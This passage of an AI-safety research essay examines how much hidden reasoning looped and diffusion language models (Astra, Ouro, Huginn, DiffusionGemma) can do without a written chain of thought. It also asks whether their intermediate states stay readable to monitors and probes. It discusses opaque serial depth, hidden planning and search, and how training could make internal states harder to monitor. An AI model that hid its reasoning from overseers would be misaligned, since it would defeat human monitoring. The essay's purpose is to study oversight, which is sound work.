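Pachocki's factor of two sounds small, but hidden reasoning may increase faster than depth. Researchers have measured how long a task models can do without written reasoning, which they call the no-CoT time horizon. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, whose author worked on that study, says that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double its horizon. If h is the horizon and L the number of layers, this means

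h is proportional to L^2.64,

because 1.3^2.64 is about 2. Doubling the layers would then multiply the horizon by about 6, and quadrupling them would multiply it by about 39.

Loops probably add much less than this. Deeper models are usually also wider, newer and better trained, so the estimate includes gains that came from those differences rather than from depth. The author says the experiments had several confounders, has little confidence in the exact figure, and expects loops to help less than new layers do. Even so, the relationship suggests that doubling a model's depth need not exactly double what it can work out silently.

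Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, objects to taking comfort from limited depth. He had been asking specialists in circuit complexity about such arguments, and so far they agreed that a depth limit rules out much only if it is very low. He calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". The forum post interprets this as hundreds of layers, since existing models already perform more than a hundred operations in sequence.

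The maze solver that doubles its reach with each layer supports Irving's point, since a wide enough network could cover about a billion steps in 30 layers. Real networks are far too narrow for this, but the example shows why theorists see no natural barrier at a few hundred layers.

Roger has proposed a far looser standard, which counts a system as reasoning primarily in text unless information passes through more than 100,000 operations in a row without taking a readable form. He estimates that GPT-3 performs about 400 such operations per token, so a model of that depth could loop 250 times before exceeding the limit. If Irving is right, a model could do a great deal of hidden planning well within that limit.

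So Pachocki's statement is good evidence of how far Astra has moved from GPT-4, but much weaker evidence of how much either model can compute before it writes a token. The better reason for calm is that, in practice, models of roughly this depth have needed to write out their work on complex tasks. Understanding AI reports that Astra often answers easier problems directly but still needs a chain of thought, though a shorter one, for harder problems.

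OpenAI could test the gradual-growth prediction by running Astra at several loop counts with written reasoning switched off. A horizon that rose slowly and levelled off would support Hobbhahn and Peigné. A sudden rise would be a warning sign they didn't expect, and outsiders could look for it without examining the network's internals.

### Whether reused weights make search easier to find

When a feed-forward network repeats a step, researchers have to discover the repetition, as Brinkmann and colleagues did in their tree-solving transformer. The Sokoban network uses the same kernels in every round, so researchers only had to understand them once. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that a looped model is slightly easier to monitor than an ordinary model of equal depth, because sharing weights restricts what it can compute. The 2.6-billion-parameter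 version of Ouro has 48 layers of weights to understand, while an ordinary model of the same depth would have 192.

They still have 192 sets of activations, though, and the same weights can have different effects in different rounds. In the maze, an attention head that detects unmarked cells next to marked ones finds almost none in the first round and many in the fifth. A block used in several rounds might also pack more functions into the same neurons, which would make it harder to interpret.

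How much existing methods help probably depends on the model. Ouro's loops resemble an ordinary transformer, which gives researchers a familiar starting point that Huginn lacks. But a probe trained on Huginn's twentieth loop would probably still work on its thirtieth, because the hidden state settles, while a probe trained on one of Ouro's loops might fail on a later one.

Repetition in a looped model also isn't evidence of search, because looped models repeat computation by design. The model reuses its weights whether it refines one answer or compares ten, so shared weights give researchers little help in telling the two apart.

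Existing probe results don't establish whether recurrent or feed-forward networks are easier to read. Probes worked well in both the recurrent Sokoban network and feed-forward Leela, but on different games and questions. Nobody appears to have run the same probes and interventions on recurrent and feed-forward language models that match in size, data and depth.

### DiffusionGemma and readable intermediate states

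*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of whether a less conventional language model remains readable. It examines a Google DeepMind text diffusion model adapted from Gemma 4, an ordinary transformer with 26 billion parameters.

DiffusionGemma writes on a canvas of 256 tokens, which it first fills at random. It then revises the whole canvas up to 48 times, though it usually stops after 12 to 16. Two things pass from one revision to the next: the current tokens, which anyone can read, and a list of numbers for each position, which nobody can read directly. The model computes this list as

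S = softmax(ℓ/τ) × W_E.

Here ℓ holds a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The temperature τ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the highest-scoring tokens, and W_E contains the list of numbers that represents each token. If the model gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 30% at some position, S is 0.7 times the list for "cat" plus 0.3 times the list for "dog". The next revision receives this blend of candidates, while the canvas shows at most one word at that position.

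If these blends count as unreadable, DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth, the longest computation between points that people can read, is at most 608,016. That is 28.6 times the 21,235 of the matching Gemma 4 model. If the blends count as readable, the depth falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure.

Engels and colleagues first tested how much information the blends have to carry. At each position, they kept only the tokens with a probability above 3% and evened out the rest. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Keeping the eight most likely tokens also worked.

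They then looked at which tokens these were, using 800 prompts from real chatbot conversations. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of the tokens matched or resembled the final token at the same or a nearby position, even in the earliest revisions, so the model was mostly passing along guesses about its answer. The top-eight version kept many unrelated tokens in later revisions. These were probably noise, since the model was by then nearly certain of its first choice, but the researchers couldn't rule out that some carried hidden reasoning.

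DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4 on a set of monitorability tests. These tests check, for example, whether someone reading the output can tell that a hint in the question affected the answer. DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning, which would normally lower its scores. But its answers usually spanned many canvases, which it completes in order like an ordinary transformer, and this may have helped.

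#### Candidates on the canvas

The case studies bear more directly on search. The researchers asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer placed before the reasoning. By the fourth revision the model favoured 9, which is the count if 400 itself is included. Over the next three revisions it filled in its reasoning and corrected the answer to 8. A model that writes from left to right could not go back and change an answer it had already written.

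Slightly earlier, the canvas had contained two drafts at once. One had a single-digit answer and the other a two-digit answer, most likely 12, which pushed every later word one place along. The two drafts were about equally probable until the model dropped the two-digit one. Engels and colleagues compare this to beam search, a method that extends several candidate texts in parallel and keeps the best. So far, they have seen the model do this only to settle spacing, not to weigh answers with different meanings.

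Someone who reads only the final text will miss some of the model's steps. In another test, the model had to continue a Fibonacci-like sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, and write "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units position. It often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the following numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold".

This is encouraging in one respect for anyone looking for mesa-optimization, because researchers could see competing candidates between revisions and observe which one was selected. Joining the tokens into complete alternatives may still be hard, especially if a future model compared plans instead of word positions.

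The result also doesn't extend to looped transformers in general. DiffusionGemma blends the lists of numbers that represent real words, which keeps the blends close to language, whereas a looped transformer passes on whatever numbers its last repeated layer produces. Engels and colleagues warn that a different design, or heavy reinforcement learning on final answers, could make a model's intermediate states much more opaque.

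### Whether findings carry over between networks

Hobbhahn and Peigné's doubts about toy models raise the question of what carries over to another architecture or a larger network. Methods seem to carry over fairly well. Engels and colleagues read DiffusionGemma's blends with the logit lens, a technique from 2020 that translates a transformer's internal states into likely words. They cite other work that applied it to models with latent thoughts, and found that activation patching changed those models' behaviour as expected.

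They also cite Liang and Pan (2026), who used activation patching on the recurrent model Mamba to find the circuit for a task first studied in a transformer. The task is to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to" with the right name, in this case "Mary". This is the clearest sign that a circuit found in one architecture can have a counterpart in another. However, Mamba has no attention heads, so its circuit can't consist of the same parts as the transformer's. Choosing the right name is also much simpler than planning.

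Detailed findings about planning have carried over less reliably to other models. The Sokoban mechanism recurred in other networks, but those networks all shared the same design and task. Gemma-3-27B's way of planning a rhyme didn't recur in the other language models tested, and the spreading rule from Cheng and Zhang's small network hasn't turned up in pretrained models that were then trained with Coconut.

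The pattern partly supports Hobbhahn and Peigné, although training and task seem to matter as much as architecture. A toy network is therefore probably a better guide to a large network trained under the same conditions than to one that only shares its looped architecture. Nobody can yet check this on the largest looped models, because OpenAI hasn't released Astra's weights. Huginn and Ouro are open, so researchers could look for the spreading rule in them before and after long reinforcement learning on path-finding problems.
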